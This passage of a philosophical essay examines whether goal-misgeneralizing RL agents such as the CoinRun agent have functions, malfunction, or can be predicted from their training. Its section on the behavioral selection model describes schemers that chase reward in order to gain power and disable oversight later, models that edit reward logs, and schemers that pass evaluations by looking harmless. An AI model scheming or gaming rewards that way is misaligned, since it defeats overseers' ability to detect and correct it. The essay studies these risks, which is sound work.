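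The result bears on Turner's forecast more than on the deflationary view of standards. If a model comes to aim at reward, that aim is another disposition produced by training, like the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right. An etiologist does not need reward to be an aim, because a heart has a function without aiming at anything. In slides about what reward corresponds to in humans, de Font Reaulx distinguishes the requirement that reward provide update signals from the requirement that it be what the agent tries to achieve. Reward could meet the first requirement without the second, and it would still be an open question whether training had given the system a standard.

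### Where gradient descent can get to

If reward selects without being an aim, the network that training produces still depends on the path training takes, so it is not a random draw from all the networks that score well. Gradient descent starts from one network and takes small steps, so it may never reach a high-scoring network whose neighbors all score badly. Of two policies with equal reward, it is more likely to reach one that still does fairly well when slightly impaired than one that a small error ruins. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions also determine which situations it learns from next, so early habits can affect all later learning.

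*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent as a form of selection even though, as Goldstein and Levinstein noted, its changes aren't random. But running right and seeking coins earned the same reward in training, so an explanation of the CoinRun agent also has to mention inductive bias.

This helps the deflationist, because if the details of an algorithm decided between two rules that earned the same reward, it is odd to call one rule the goal of training and the other a mistake. An etiologist can answer that the coin still caused the reward and the wall didn't, whichever rule the network learned. That explains what the behavior was kept for, but not how the network should have extended its training to new levels.

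### The dispute over the word

In the 2023 essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Soares objects to the term "goal misgeneralization" and describes two ways a system that learned to make people happy could later turn out badly.

The system might have a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but differs in extreme ones. As it becomes more powerful, it reaches those extreme cases and pursues the wrong thing. Or it might never have pursued happiness at all, but had a mixture of drives that happened to balance out into kind behavior in training, until new conditions or greater capabilities upset the balance. Soares says that these failures need different remedies. Developers have to make a faulty concept match the intended one even in extreme cases. If the system has a mixture of drives, they have to get it to care about one thing in particular.

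Soares considers "misgeneralization" misleading for both failures, and more so for the unbalanced mixture. When primates became clever enough to invent condoms, they had no concept of genetic fitness guiding them, so they were not extending one incorrectly. The CoinRun agent looks more like the primates than like a system with a faulty concept. It had one main proxy instead of a delicate mixture, but it hardly responded to the coin, so there is little sign that it had a coin concept to extend wrongly.

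One reader replied that a single wrong goal and a thousand small ones differ only in degree, since both are wrong and what counts as one "clean" goal depends on the concepts we use to describe it. That seems right as a point about counting goals, but the distinction can still matter in practice. Examples of extreme cases might correct a faulty concept, whereas a mixture of drives might produce the right behavior on those examples too and then fail elsewhere.

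A commenter on the essay objected that the prefix in "misgeneralization" suggests there was a natural, correct generalization that the system missed, when the system had only done something the programmer didn't want. The commenter proposed "malgeneralization" for an outcome that is merely unwelcome. Byrnes defended the existing word by comparing the case to software that departs from its programmer's plan. The commenter accepted that "misgeneralize" could work like "misbehave" rather than "misfire", but still thought it would confuse people. Byrnes was open to alternatives but not convinced by "malgeneralization".

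They disagree about very little. A gun misfires by the standard of how guns work, but a child can misbehave by somebody else's rules. A deflationist can keep using "misgeneralize" if it is like "misbehave", because the standard then belongs to the programmer. The commenter worries that readers will still hear "misfire" and suppose that the training data singled out coins. As far as behavior in the training levels could show, the data did not. An etiologist might say that the reward rule singled out coins, since its code rewards a coin in any position. But during training the rule only rewarded coins at the right-hand end, and only those rewards changed the weights.

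### Selection without a norm

A deflationist still has to explain and predict behavior, and can do so by appealing to selection, much as biologists do. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) sets out a general version of this approach. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI system that influences the system's actions. A pattern is selected when it gains influence, and it tends to gain influence when it causes behavior that leads to it being strengthened.

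They suggest, as an illustration, measuring influence by disabling the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of the system's actions change. If p(a) is the usual probability of action a, and p′(a) is its probability with the pattern disabled, the influence in that context is:

Σₐ p′(a) ln(p′(a) / p(a))

Suppose an agent early in training jumps at a certain gap 60% of the time, and would jump 50% of the time without one group of weights. The influence of those weights is about 0.02. If the agent later jumps 90% of the time, but would still jump 50% of the time without them, their influence has risen to about 0.51. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent ought to jump.

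To forecast which patterns will have influence once people are using a system, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects. In their main example, a coding model gets reward for passing tests and for a good score from a second model that judges its work. Reward strengthens the patterns responsible for it, and those patterns then have influence in deployment. Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible under this scheme:

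- *Fitness-seekers* pursue influence in deployment itself, or something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* pursue something that influence in deployment would help bring about. A model that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the distant future would seek high reward now in order to be deployed and gain power later.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motivations, such as passing tests in one context and flattering the user in another, that together produce the most highly rewarded behavior.

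In this simplified picture, all three behave alike in training. Mallen (2026), in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that they may act very differently afterward. A schemer would try to gain long-term power, perhaps by disabling oversight. A fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever its environment rewarded. A kludge's behavior would depend on its parts, and it might carry on much as it did in training. The CoinRun agent resembles a very simple kludge, with a habit of running right and a set of responses to obstacles.

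Developers can sometimes tell such motivations apart before deployment. In an "honest test", they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward will accept, while one that seeks influence in deployment will refuse because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it.

The graph also requires a distinction much like Sober's. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file where the training program records its rewards. As long as passing tests is the only way to get a high number, this motivation earns reward and gains influence. If the model learns to edit the log file, it can get the number without the reward, and training stops strengthening the motivation. Like the wall that accompanied the coin, the log entry accompanied reward without causing it. Mallen and Shlegeris need this distinction to work out when the motivation will stop spreading,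 but they don't have to say that the model would be failing at anything.

On this view, a motivation that developers intend is one more candidate in the graph, with no special status. If a model can sometimes get more reward by disobeying instructions, then wanting to follow instructions is less fit than some alternatives.

Several motivations are equally fit, so selection does not favor one over another. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore turn to what they call implicit priors, meaning all the other influences on which patterns a network ends up with. Schemers might be more likely than fitness-seekers because a great many long-term goals would lead a model to scheme. But a fitness-seeker can skip the reasoning that connects reward to a distant goal, and training may favor the quicker computation. Pretraining matters too. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without adopting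 certain rewarded forms of cheating because they never tried them. One commenter objected that counting possible goals proves nothing unless the count reflects how neural networks learn, which is a fair criticism of the argument that schemers are more likely.

The forecast therefore depends heavily on the priors, which nobody knows well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* judges that the misalignment of current systems "increasingly resembles" fitness-seeking, and Højmark and colleagues' results also suggest this, but neither gives a way to calculate the priors for a new model. Developers' own tests further complicate the forecast, because rejecting models that behave badly in evaluations may remove reward-seekers and leave schemers that are good at looking harmless. Mallen adds that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an advanced system's motivations.

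### Whether a selected function is already a standard

An etiologist can accept nearly all of this and say that it describes selected functions in other words. In the behavioral selection model, a pattern has influence because behavior it caused in the past led to reward. On Butlin's account, features acquire functions in this way. The function is just a fact about the pattern's history, so a deflationist who accepts that history has already accepted that the pattern has a function.

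A deflationist can still reject the step from function to standard. Many histories explain how something came to be as it is without implying that it should do anything. The etiologist will answer that the agent's training history is special because it singles out one effect, getting coins, from the others that accompanied it. We can then sort later episodes by whether the agent produces that effect. If "supposed to" means only that the episode falls into the group where it does, a deflationist has no reason to object, and the dispute is about vocabulary. If it means that missing the coin was bad in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, the history of the weights doesn't seem to establish that.

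Calling the coin a standard rather than a cause makes no difference to forecasts. Two researchers who disagree about which word to use can still make the same predictions from the same training records.

The choice between the etiological and deflationary views makes some difference when the reward is faulty. Suppose developers unintentionally reward a coding model for satisfying tests that contain errors, and it learns to write code that gives the wrong answers those tests expect. On the etiological view, the model meets the standard set by training but fails the developers' standard. A deflationist recognizes only the developers' standard, which is simpler and avoids seeming to excuse the model. The etiological description makes clear that the model learned exactly what was rewarded, which matters to anyone deciding whether to fix the model or the tests, but a deflationist can report that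 as a fact about the training.

The two views also differ on systems that nobody has any wishes about. If the game studio closes and leaves a copy of the CoinRun agent running on a forgotten server, an etiologist can say that the agent still fails each time it misses a coin, while a deflationist would say that nothing is wrong with its behavior anymore. Hardly any decision seems to depend on who is right.

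Whether training sets a standard matters more if a network's internal states can be true or false. Williams's earlier work used training history to decide whether a model is mistaken if it still answers "Warsaw" after Poland has moved its capital. A deflationist cannot do this, because on the deflationary view training history sets no standard for the answer. They could let users' purposes decide, as Williams later did, or say that the answer is wrong only in the sense that we would call the sentence false. But anyone who thinks that a model can misrepresent the world, whatever its users want from it, needs some other standard, and training history is one of the few candidates.

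## Whether a misgeneralizing model is malfunctioning

If training sets a standard for the CoinRun agent, the agent falls short of it whenever it runs past a coin, but it isn't necessarily malfunctioning. It could have a broken part, like a silent radio with a blown fuse. Its parts could be intact but working outside the conditions in which training preserved them, like a good radio in a tunnel. Or its parts could be correctly doing something other than getting coins, just as a clock mistaken for a radio isn't failing when it plays nothing.

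None of the four views supports the first diagnosis, because moving the coin did not change the weights. Most people would call the agent broken if a disk error had instead scrambled some of its weights and it had then jumped on the spot until time ran out.

On the behavioral view, the agent is competently pursuing a goal other than the intended one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it this way, as an agent that learned "go to the end of the level" instead of "collect the coin". Shah and colleagues' definition comes close to ruling out breakage, since a misgeneralizing model must still have the capabilities that the intended goal requires. A deflationist would accept the description but would not say that the agent acts "correctly", because on that view training gave it no standard of correctness.

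On the artifact view, the agent serves the game studio's purpose but fails at the researchers', and it can fail without any part of it breaking. An engineer might call this a design fault, since the agent and every copy of it were unsuited to scattered coins from the day training ended.

The etiological view usually supports the diagnosis that a misgeneralizing model's parts are intact but operating in the wrong conditions, because of a distinction Millikan drew in 1984.

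### Normal conditions

Millikan capitalizes "Normal" to mark it as a technical term. According to Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, a Normal explanation is an account of how items of a certain kind mostly managed to perform their function in the past. Hearts managed to circulate blood because they had oxygen, a closed circuit of blood vessels and regular electrical impulses, so these are Normal conditions for circulating blood. A fuller explanation would add where the oxygen and the impulses came from, and a complete one would include the fact that gravity stayed constant.

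If someone loses a lot of blood, their heart may contract as strongly as before and still circulate very little. The heart is failing to perform its function, but replacing it would not fix the problem, which is the lost blood.

Normal conditions need not be common. A sperm cell can perform its function only if there is an ovum to fertilize, and most never meet one. The presence of an ovum is still a Normal condition, because one was present when sperm succeeded.

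In CoinRun, running right got the agent to the coin because the coin was at the right-hand end. The coin's position was therefore a Normal condition for running right, and the researchers removed that condition. On this account, the agent fails to perform its function but does not malfunction.

Being off distribution often coincides with the absence of Normal conditions, but each can occur without the other. Suppose a level has a background color that never appeared in training, and the agent still takes the coin at the end. The level is off distribution, but everything that explained the agent's earlier successes is still in place. Conversely, in some training mazes, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese near the upper right corner but not in it. Those mazes were on distribution, but they lacked the condition that made heading for the corner a good way to find cheese.

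Plain incompetence, like goal misgeneralization, can occur without malfunction. An agent that gets stuck because someone has changed the contrast of its image also has intact weights and unfamiliar input. The two differ in which dispositions have lost their Normal conditions. Altered contrast interferes with nearly everything the agent does, including jumping. Moving the coin removed a condition for running right but left the conditions for jumping and dodging in place. In Millikan's terms, goal misgeneralization occurs, roughly, when the skills keep their Normal conditions but the disposition that directs them loses one.

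### Mismatch and disease

Philosophers of medicine have argued over a similar distinction in trying to work out what counts as a disease. Matthewson and Griffiths (2017), in *Biological Criteria of Disease*, hold that an organism cannot be in a pathological state unless something has gone wrong for it from a purely biological point of view. They describe four ways this can happen, and Veit (2021) goes through their examples in *Biological normativity*.

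The db/db mouse becomes obese because it has faulty receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger. This is mechanism failure. Male glow-worms in brightly lit settlements fail to find mates because the environment is abNormal, although their mate-finding mechanism is working as selection designed it. A monkey flower on poor ground flowers early and sets few seeds. It is responding as it should to a condition monkey flowers have always faced, but it does worse than plants on better ground. Matthewson and Griffiths call this an inhospitable environment. Their remaining case is heuristic failure, as when a water flea's young grow defensive spikes because their mother met many predators. If the predators then disappear, the young carry the burden of spikes they don't need, even though growing them was a reasonable response to the mother's experience.

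The CoinRun agent seems similar to the glow-worms, but not in every respect. According to The Conversation's *Light pollution is taking the sparkle out of glow worm mating*, artificial light may hide the female's glow and also stun the male so that he stops moving. A motionless male is more like the agent with the altered contrast than the one that runs skilfully past a coin.

The lost bet is a surprisingly good comparison. Veit repeats the example of people born in cold climates, who develop fewer sweat glands and may suffer for it if they move somewhere hot. The CoinRun network was also shaped by its early surroundings. It trained on levels with every coin at the right-hand end, so it developed little tendency to respond to coins. Strictly, the bet belongs to the learning algorithm, not the finished network. The same missed coin can reflect both a heuristic failure of the process that built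 the agent and an abNormal environment for the features that process built.

Peter Schwartz objected in 2017 that something going wrong *for* an organism is different from something being wrong *with* it, and that only mechanism failure is necessary for disease. Veit replies that biologists routinely make all four kinds of judgment, so dismissing three of them as mere ways of speaking is a mistake. Schwartz's distinction still seems right for the CoinRun agent. Matthewson and Griffiths could accept it here, because they don't hold that everything that goes wrong for an organism is a disease, which would mean that anyone who ate slightly less than usual was ill.

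A simple test for separating many of these cases is to return the system to the environment where it used to work. In a training level, the CoinRun agent would collect the coin as before, while the agent with scrambled weights would keep jumping. The test is less reliable for organisms because a bad environment can leave damage. Matthewson and Griffiths give carbon monoxide poisoning as a human example of an abNormal environment, but the gas stays in the victim's blood for hours after a rescue.

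Comparing the agent with others of its kind would not help. Boorse's theory of health compares an organism's parts with what is typical for its species, sex and age. Veit reports the objection that a parasite which infected everyone for generations would then stop counting as a disease. Schwartz is willing to say that the infected state might become a new norm of health, which Veit finds very hard to believe. This problem is common with trained networks, because identical copies all fail together. On an account based on history, they can at least count as failing.

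### Whether selected functions allow malfunction at all

Davies (2000), in *Malfunctions*, argues that the etiological theory can't explain malfunction, though its defenders often cite its ability to do so as an advantage. Selection preserved hearts that could pump. If belonging to the functional kind "heart" requires the property that selection preserved, then a heart that cannot pump isn't a member, and the norm for hearts no more applies to it than to a kidney. Widening the kind to every heart-like variant would include the defective heart, but also the variants that selection eliminated, which were never selected for anything.

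The argument is weaker for hearts that once worked and then became diseased, because a defender can say that an item joins the kind by starting out with the capacity and need not keep it. For hearts that are defective from birth, a defender can instead define the kind by descent from successful hearts together with a structure reasonably close to theirs. In Holt-Oram syndrome, a mutation in a single gene often leaves a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The heart pumps less well, but it developed almost normally, so it counts as a defective heart. A shapeless lump of tissue in the same place would not count as a heart at all. This definition leaves the boundary of the kind vague, as most boundaries in biology are.

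The reply applies to networks without much trouble. If a few download errors corrupt a copy of the CoinRun network so that it never works, it is still reasonable to call it a faulty copy, because it was copied from the original and shares almost all its weights. A file of random numbers of the same length isn't a faulty copy, because it wasn't copied from the network and doesn't share its weights.

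However, Davies's argument doesn't apply to the agent that ran past the coin, because that agent has every structural property that training preserved and so belongs to the kind even by the strictest rule. If Davies were right, the scrambled agent would no longer count as malfunctioning under the etiological theory, but the misgeneralizing agent would still have a function it doesn't perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Davies for the broader view that biology doesn't need a naturalistic notion of malfunction, which is close to what a deflationist says about training.

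### Beetles, bottles and penguins

Ecologists have studied animals in a position much like the agent's. In *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) describe animals that rely on a cue that is no longer associated with a good outcome because people have suddenly altered the environment. The animals still follow the cue, and survive or reproduce less well as a result. This is called an evolutionary trap, or an ecological trap if the cue guides habitat choice.

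In *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, Robertson and Blumstein (2019) retell a case that Gwynne and Rentz reported in 1983. Males of the giant jewel beetle, an Australian species, judge possible mates by their size, reddish-brown color and bumpy surface. Some discarded beer bottles were also brown, with bumps around the base, and males mobbed them while ignoring fertile females nearby. The manufacturer later removed the bumps from the design, and the males went back to mating with females.

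Nothing had gone wrong inside the beetles, although WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013) says that animals in such traps "get confused". Their ancestors' preference for large, brown, bumpy things lasted because those things were females, and it worked the same way near a bottle.

The bottle case differs from CoinRun because bottles look like females, while nothing in the CoinRun test looks like a coin. African penguins are a closer match. Young penguins travel to feed in cold water with a lot of chlorophyll, which used to indicate plenty of sardines and anchovies. Overfishing has removed most of the fish without changing the water, so the penguins still go there and find little to eat. Similarly, the CoinRun agent still goes to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin was in training, after the coin has been moved.

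Robertson and Blumstein call a harmful choice a trap only if the animals would have done better with another available option. The CoinRun test meets this condition, because the researchers put the coin only in places the agent could reach. A trap is severe if animals prefer the worse option, and milder if they can't tell the options apart. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent was in something like a severe trap, because it kept following the anti-expert and incurring penalties when it would have done better by ignoring it.

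The parallel with training fails after the environment changes. *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer et al., 2005) discusses how native species can respond to a new selective regime by evolving or learning. Individual animals also differ, so a trap rarely affects all of them. The CoinRun agent's weights were fixed and its copies were identical, so missing coins, however often, would not have changed it.

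A beetle that courts a bottle leaves fewer offspring, so it fails by two standards, one set by its selection history and the other by its prospects for reproducing. Matthewson and Griffiths treat these as separate sources of biological norms. Once the agent's training had stopped, points no longer affected which weights lasted, so missing coins didn't hurt its prospects and only the historical standard applied. Researchers can also retrain a network whenever they can afford to, whereas nobody can rerun the beetles' evolution with bottles present.

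### An actor and a critic, both intact

Robertson and Blumstein warn that people are often unaware of the cues that guide an animal's choices. Langosco and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with the CoinRun agent. Its critic, which predicts reward, assigned high value to the end wall, but its actor ran right and kept going through the wall if it could. An actor that shared the critic's proxy should have stopped at the wall, or gone back to it after passing through.

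Langosco and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each part of the picture would alter the critic's prediction, to find out what the critic was responding to. The resulting maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The researchers conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. They add that such a mismatch could make an agent fail even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

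Once training had stopped, the critic's predictions no longer affected the agent's moves, so the mismatch between the two in the tests was not a communication failure. Their proxies had never conflicted during training either, because a level ended at the coin and no agent got past the wall.

When the agent as a whole failed, the features that detect enemies and time the agent's jumps were plainly still doing what training kept them for. The critic was not, if its function was to predict reward, because it predicted points at an empty wall. Like the actor, it had lost a Normal condition, and it was no more broken than the actor.

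Whether the actor's tendency to run right malfunctioned depends on how far along the chain of effects its function extends. If the function includes getting the coin, the tendency failed to perform it. Fagerberg and Garson argue that an item's proper function is only its proximal (most immediate) effect, though they admit that nearly every other theorist who has looked closely at the question disagrees. On their view, the tendency's function would presumably be to move the character right, which it did. The etiological view would then agree with the behavioral view that the tendency was correctly doing something other than getting the coin, and only the whole agent would have failed to get what its training rewarded.

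Defining a part's function by its proximal effects helps anyone making repairs, because a failure of function then points to something wrong in the part. But an engineer who checked every part of the CoinRun agent against its proximal function would pass them all, and the agent would still miss the coin. Philosophers of medicine more often worry about the opposite case, in which a part is broken but the organism may be perfectly well. Boorse (2024) replies to Jerome Wakefield's criticism that Boorse overlooks the difference between disease of a part and disease of the organism. One example in that dispute is a single dead cell.

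### What to fix

Someone who believes the agent is broken will look for damage, restore a backup or switch to another copy. None of this helps when the weights are intact, because the backup or the other copy will run past the coin too.

Making a misgeneralizing agent more competent in general may make its behavior worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using one model to predict the results of its actions and another to predict the reward those results will bring. Better predictions about the world should help if poor ones caused the system's mistakes, but if its reward model is biased, they could make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

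If the problem is a missing Normal condition, one remedy is to restore it. Experimental closures of fishing grounds improved the survival of African penguin chicks without changing the birds' preferences. Conservationists can also alter the misleading cue. Hatchling sea turtles find the sea by the glow of the night sky over the water, but bright lamps on land draw them the wrong way. More than 83 coastal municipalities in Florida have adopted recommendations for lights that turtles cannot see or that point downward. Counts of green turtle nests there have risen a hundredfold, though Robertson and Blumstein also credit other conservation work.

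The equivalent for CoinRun would be to run the agent only in levels with the coin at the end. This takes little effort and no new training, but it works only while somebody controls the levels. Florida's lighting rules have a similar weakness, since they depend on local ordinances, some of which have loopholes, and on property owners who may not cooperate.

The other remedy is to train on a wider range of conditions, as Langosco and colleagues did when they scattered the coins in a few of the training levels. An etiologist would say that this replaces the disposition to run right with a disposition to go where the coin is, rather than repairing the old one. The explanation of the new disposition's success no longer depends on the right-hand end, but it will depend on something else, such as how coins look on the screen. An agent that finds coins by their color may run past a blue one.

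## Whether functions predict behavior after the environment changes

An agent that finds coins by shape would collect a blue coin, while an agent that finds them by color would run past it, even though both have the same function. People still often predict what things will do from their functions, and they are usually right. For example, anyone who recognizes an alarm clock can say roughly when it will ring. Whether such predictions work for a trained agent in a changed environment depends on what they assume.

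### Three ways to predict a system

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for prediction, called stances. Taking the physical stance means finding out what a system is made of and what is acting on it, then applying the laws of physics. A cook does this roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. Taking the design stance means ignoring the materials and assuming that the system will behave as designed. Someone who sets an alarm clock doesn't need to know whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly.

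In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) explains that predicting a system's behavior from the design stance means dividing it into parts with functions and assuming that each part will perform its function. The prediction fails if a part breaks, and breakdowns are predictable only from the physical stance. The intentional stance is riskier because it also requires assuming that the design is good. Someone who expects a chess computer to make the best move may be wrong either because the machine has failed or because its program has a weakness.

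The CoinRun agent had learned to get coins, so a design-stance prediction was that it would get this coin. That prediction was wrong, although nothing had broken. Dennett says that design-stance predictions about a computer come true as long as it doesn't break down, but he is thinking of someone who knows the program and can follow its instructions in a new case. Nobody wrote instructions for the CoinRun agent. We know from the reward rule what training kept the agent's behavior for, but not how the network produces that behavior. Calculating the agent's moves from its weights one screen at a time, the nearest equivalent of the physical stance, doesn't reveal what each part of the network does.

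To use the intentional stance, a forecaster must first assign the agent a goal. A forecaster who took the goal from the training reward would have expected the agent to go for the coin. Another who had watched it run past several coins could have assumed that it wanted to go right and predicted the next level correctly, but only after seeing how it behaved in the changed environment.

Dennett's claim about the products of selection is cautious. He imagines a distant planet whose inhabitants evolved by natural selection, and says we can expect them to respond appropriately to "at least some of the more common event-types" there. That claim doesn't cover a coin in the middle of a level, which never occurred in the CoinRun agent's training.

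The online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies Dennett's ideas to AI and accepts that intentional predictions will fail under some distribution shifts. It suggests that understanding a system's mechanism is the best way to predict how it will behave on new kinds of input. A comment on the essay argues that the intentional stance's success in every situation so far is no reason to expect it to work in a very different one, such as a situation where it predicts that an AI system causes human extinction. To trust a prediction like that, the commenter wants details of the mechanism, trends from experiments or an analysis of inductive biases.

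### Several policies with one function

A toy example shows why the function alone isn't enough to predict behavior. An agent starts each episode in the middle of a corridor, with a coin worth 10 points at one end. The coin is always at the right-hand end during training, but afterward it is at either end equally often. The table gives the average reward for three policies the agent might have learned.

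| Policy | Coin always on the right | Coin on either side equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | 10 | 5 |
| Go to the coin | 10 | 10 |
| Go right if the coin is there, otherwise stand still | 10 | 5 |

All three policies earn 10 in training, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. Training would have kept any of them for the same effect, getting the coin. Someone who knows only that the agent's function is to get the coin therefore can't tell which policy it has, whether it will average 5 or 10 after the change, or how it would fail. An agent that always goes right runs competently to the wrong end, which is goal misgeneralization, while standing still looks more like a capability failure.

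While the coin stays on the right, we can predict from the function that the agent will get it, because all three policies do. Knowing the function is enough to predict the result when every policy that training might have kept would lead to the same one. It is no longer enough once a change in the environment makes their results differ.

Varying the training a little makes going to the coin score slightly higher than going right, instead of the same. If the coin is on the left in 2% of training episodes, going to the coin averages 10 points and going right averages 9.8.

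### What the training cues add

An etiologist can reply that we should predict behavior from the function together with what we know about training. We know how the training levels were arranged, and so which cues an agent could have relied on to perform its function. In the corridor, the coin's side was always a reliable cue, so we can predict that an agent that used it will fail when the coin moves to the other side. Ecologists identify evolutionary traps in much the same way, by asking which cue no longer indicates what it used to.

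The cues also help predict which skills will persist. CoinRun's obstacles varied from level to level, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorizing a sequence of jumps. It had to respond to the obstacles themselves, which it could still do wherever the coin was. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires both a proxy for the reward and training diverse enough to produce robust skills. They add that these conditions are "by no means sufficient".

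This kind of reasoning has had some success. Keys and Chests, in which an agent collected keys it didn't need, came from a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett, and Evan Hubinger suggested a maze with cheese always in one corner. Both saw where an agent might go wrong by considering the reward and the arrangement of the training levels, which is more useful than knowing only that the agent's function is to open chests or reach cheese. However, neither could guarantee that an agent would learn the proxy.

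Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun to test more directly whether the reliability of a cue matters. They trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of the training levels. They then measured how often each agent missed the coin and went to the end in levels where the coin's position was always random. To check for lost skill, they also measured how often each agent died or got stuck in levels like its training levels. Agents missed the coin much less often when its position was random in just 2% of their training levels, and more randomization reduced the misses further.

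On the etiological view, every agent in this series had the same function, because the game rewarded only coins throughout. Their dispositions differed because the right-hand end was a less reliable cue for some of them. The experiment therefore supports the etiologist's reply, but it also shows that the function contributes little to the prediction without information about the cues.

Knowing both the function and the cues doesn't tell us how strongly an agent will rely on a cue. Always going right still earns about 98% of the available reward when 2% of the coins are elsewhere, and it was not obvious in advance that such a small difference would be enough to change the agent's behavior. "Go right" was also an imperfect description of the agent trained without random coins, which missed slightly fewer coins than an agent that ignored them would have. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat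 surprised that their cheese-seeking agents kept heading for the corner when it was an imperfect guide to the cheese's location.

The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) considers whether anyone could have predicted what the CoinRun agent would learn, and suggests that training favors the simplest goal that works. In a network with three adjustable weights, a policy that fixes one weight leaves a surface of settings that would work, while a policy that fixes two leaves only a line, and gradient descent seems more likely to reach a surface than a line. "Go to the end" presumably fixes fewer weights than "pick up the coin and go to the end". A reader replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more. The post doesn't test the conjecture experimentally, and simplicity can't predict which of two equally simple cues an agent will learn to follow.

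### Yellow gems and red lines

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, so color and shape were equally reliable cues and position was not useful. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). Someone who knew the function and the cues could have predicted that the agent would probably find its way through the maze to one of the two objects, but they would have needed to know something about the network to predict which one.

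Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out where this preference came from. They noticed that the original comparison was slightly unfair, because shrinking the agent's view to 64 by 64 pixels made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. So they redrew the objects in pure colors and used small mazes without dead ends. The first agent they trained in this simpler game still preferred the yellow gem.

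They then trained 100 agents the same way, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most of them remained competent, so the agents differed in what they pursued, not in how well they could move around.

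The explanation seems to be that a network receives a picture as separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either grid. A green line looks much like the training line to an agent that uses the green grid, but an agent that uses the red grid can pick out a yellow gem more easily than a green line. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, agents trained on a yellow line split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and a green one.

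This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how the agents chose between a yellow gem and a red line, so the choice of grid explains much but not all of the variation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that shape mattered to it too. In another experiment, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

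These results are a problem for predicting behavior from function. Within each experiment, all the agents had the same function, training method and available cues, yet the seed alone made some of them pursue different things. The results also make it harder to say what the cues were. A person looking at the maze would list color and shape, but for many of these agents the important difference was between the red and green grids.

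### Predicting preferences from a training record

Brown and Young tried to predict what agents would pursue from the whole sequence of tasks the agents had trained on. Their 298 agents moved around small mazes and earned a point for reaching an object with a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. They lost a tenth of a point for each step that didn't reach it. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one object and then another. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object worth no points.

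Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if it reached either. They used 24 objects, which gave 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Some of the objects had a color or shape that no agent had trained to pursue.

Nothing in training had required the agents to have stable preferences between these objects, so Brown and Young tested whether they did. They gave each object a score based on an agent's choices in three-quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict its choices in the rest. They got the direction of the preference right 89.73% of the time. This shows that an agent's preferences were fairly coherent, but not that anyone could have predicted them from training, because the scores came from the agent's behavior in the new mazes.

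For that harder task, they developed a method called latent policy gradients. Instead of simulating a network with 4.8 million weights, it simulates how training would change ten numbers, w, one for each color and shape. The value of an object to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

where φ records the object's color and shape, and S is a table of numbers that determines how readily the agent learns to value each feature and how learning about one feature affects the others. If the object is the only one in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is

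P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, reaching the second and reaching neither are in the ratio eᵛ¹ : eᵛ² : 1. The simulated training then adjusts w, a little at a time, to increase

J = P + τh(P)

The first term increases with the probability of reaching the rewarded object. The second, in which h(P) measures how uncertain the outcome is, stops the agent from becoming perfectly reliable. If there is no distractor, each adjustment is proportional to

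∇J = (1 − τv) P(1 − P) Sᵀφ

The adjustments shrink to zero when v reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's best estimate of τ was 0.698, so training pushes the value of the rewarded object toward about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching it about 81% of the time.

If a stage of training runs until the adjustments stop, its overall effect is

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

The numerator is the difference between the value the object should end up with and its current value. So an agent that already values an object highly has little left to learn about it. Psychologists have found a similar effect, called blocking, in animals that learn to associate a signal with a reward.

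Brown and Young's estimates of S show how much earlier training can matter. Suppose for simplicity that all values start at zero. If an agent trains only on a red cross, the formula gives a blue cross a value of about 0.90 and a red ring about 0.35, so the agent should prefer the cross. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, it already values red when it meets the red cross, and learns less about the shape. The blue cross then gets about 0.28 and the red ring about 0.88, so the agent should prefer the ring. Among the actual agents, one that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross also valued crosses much less than one that trained only on the red cross.

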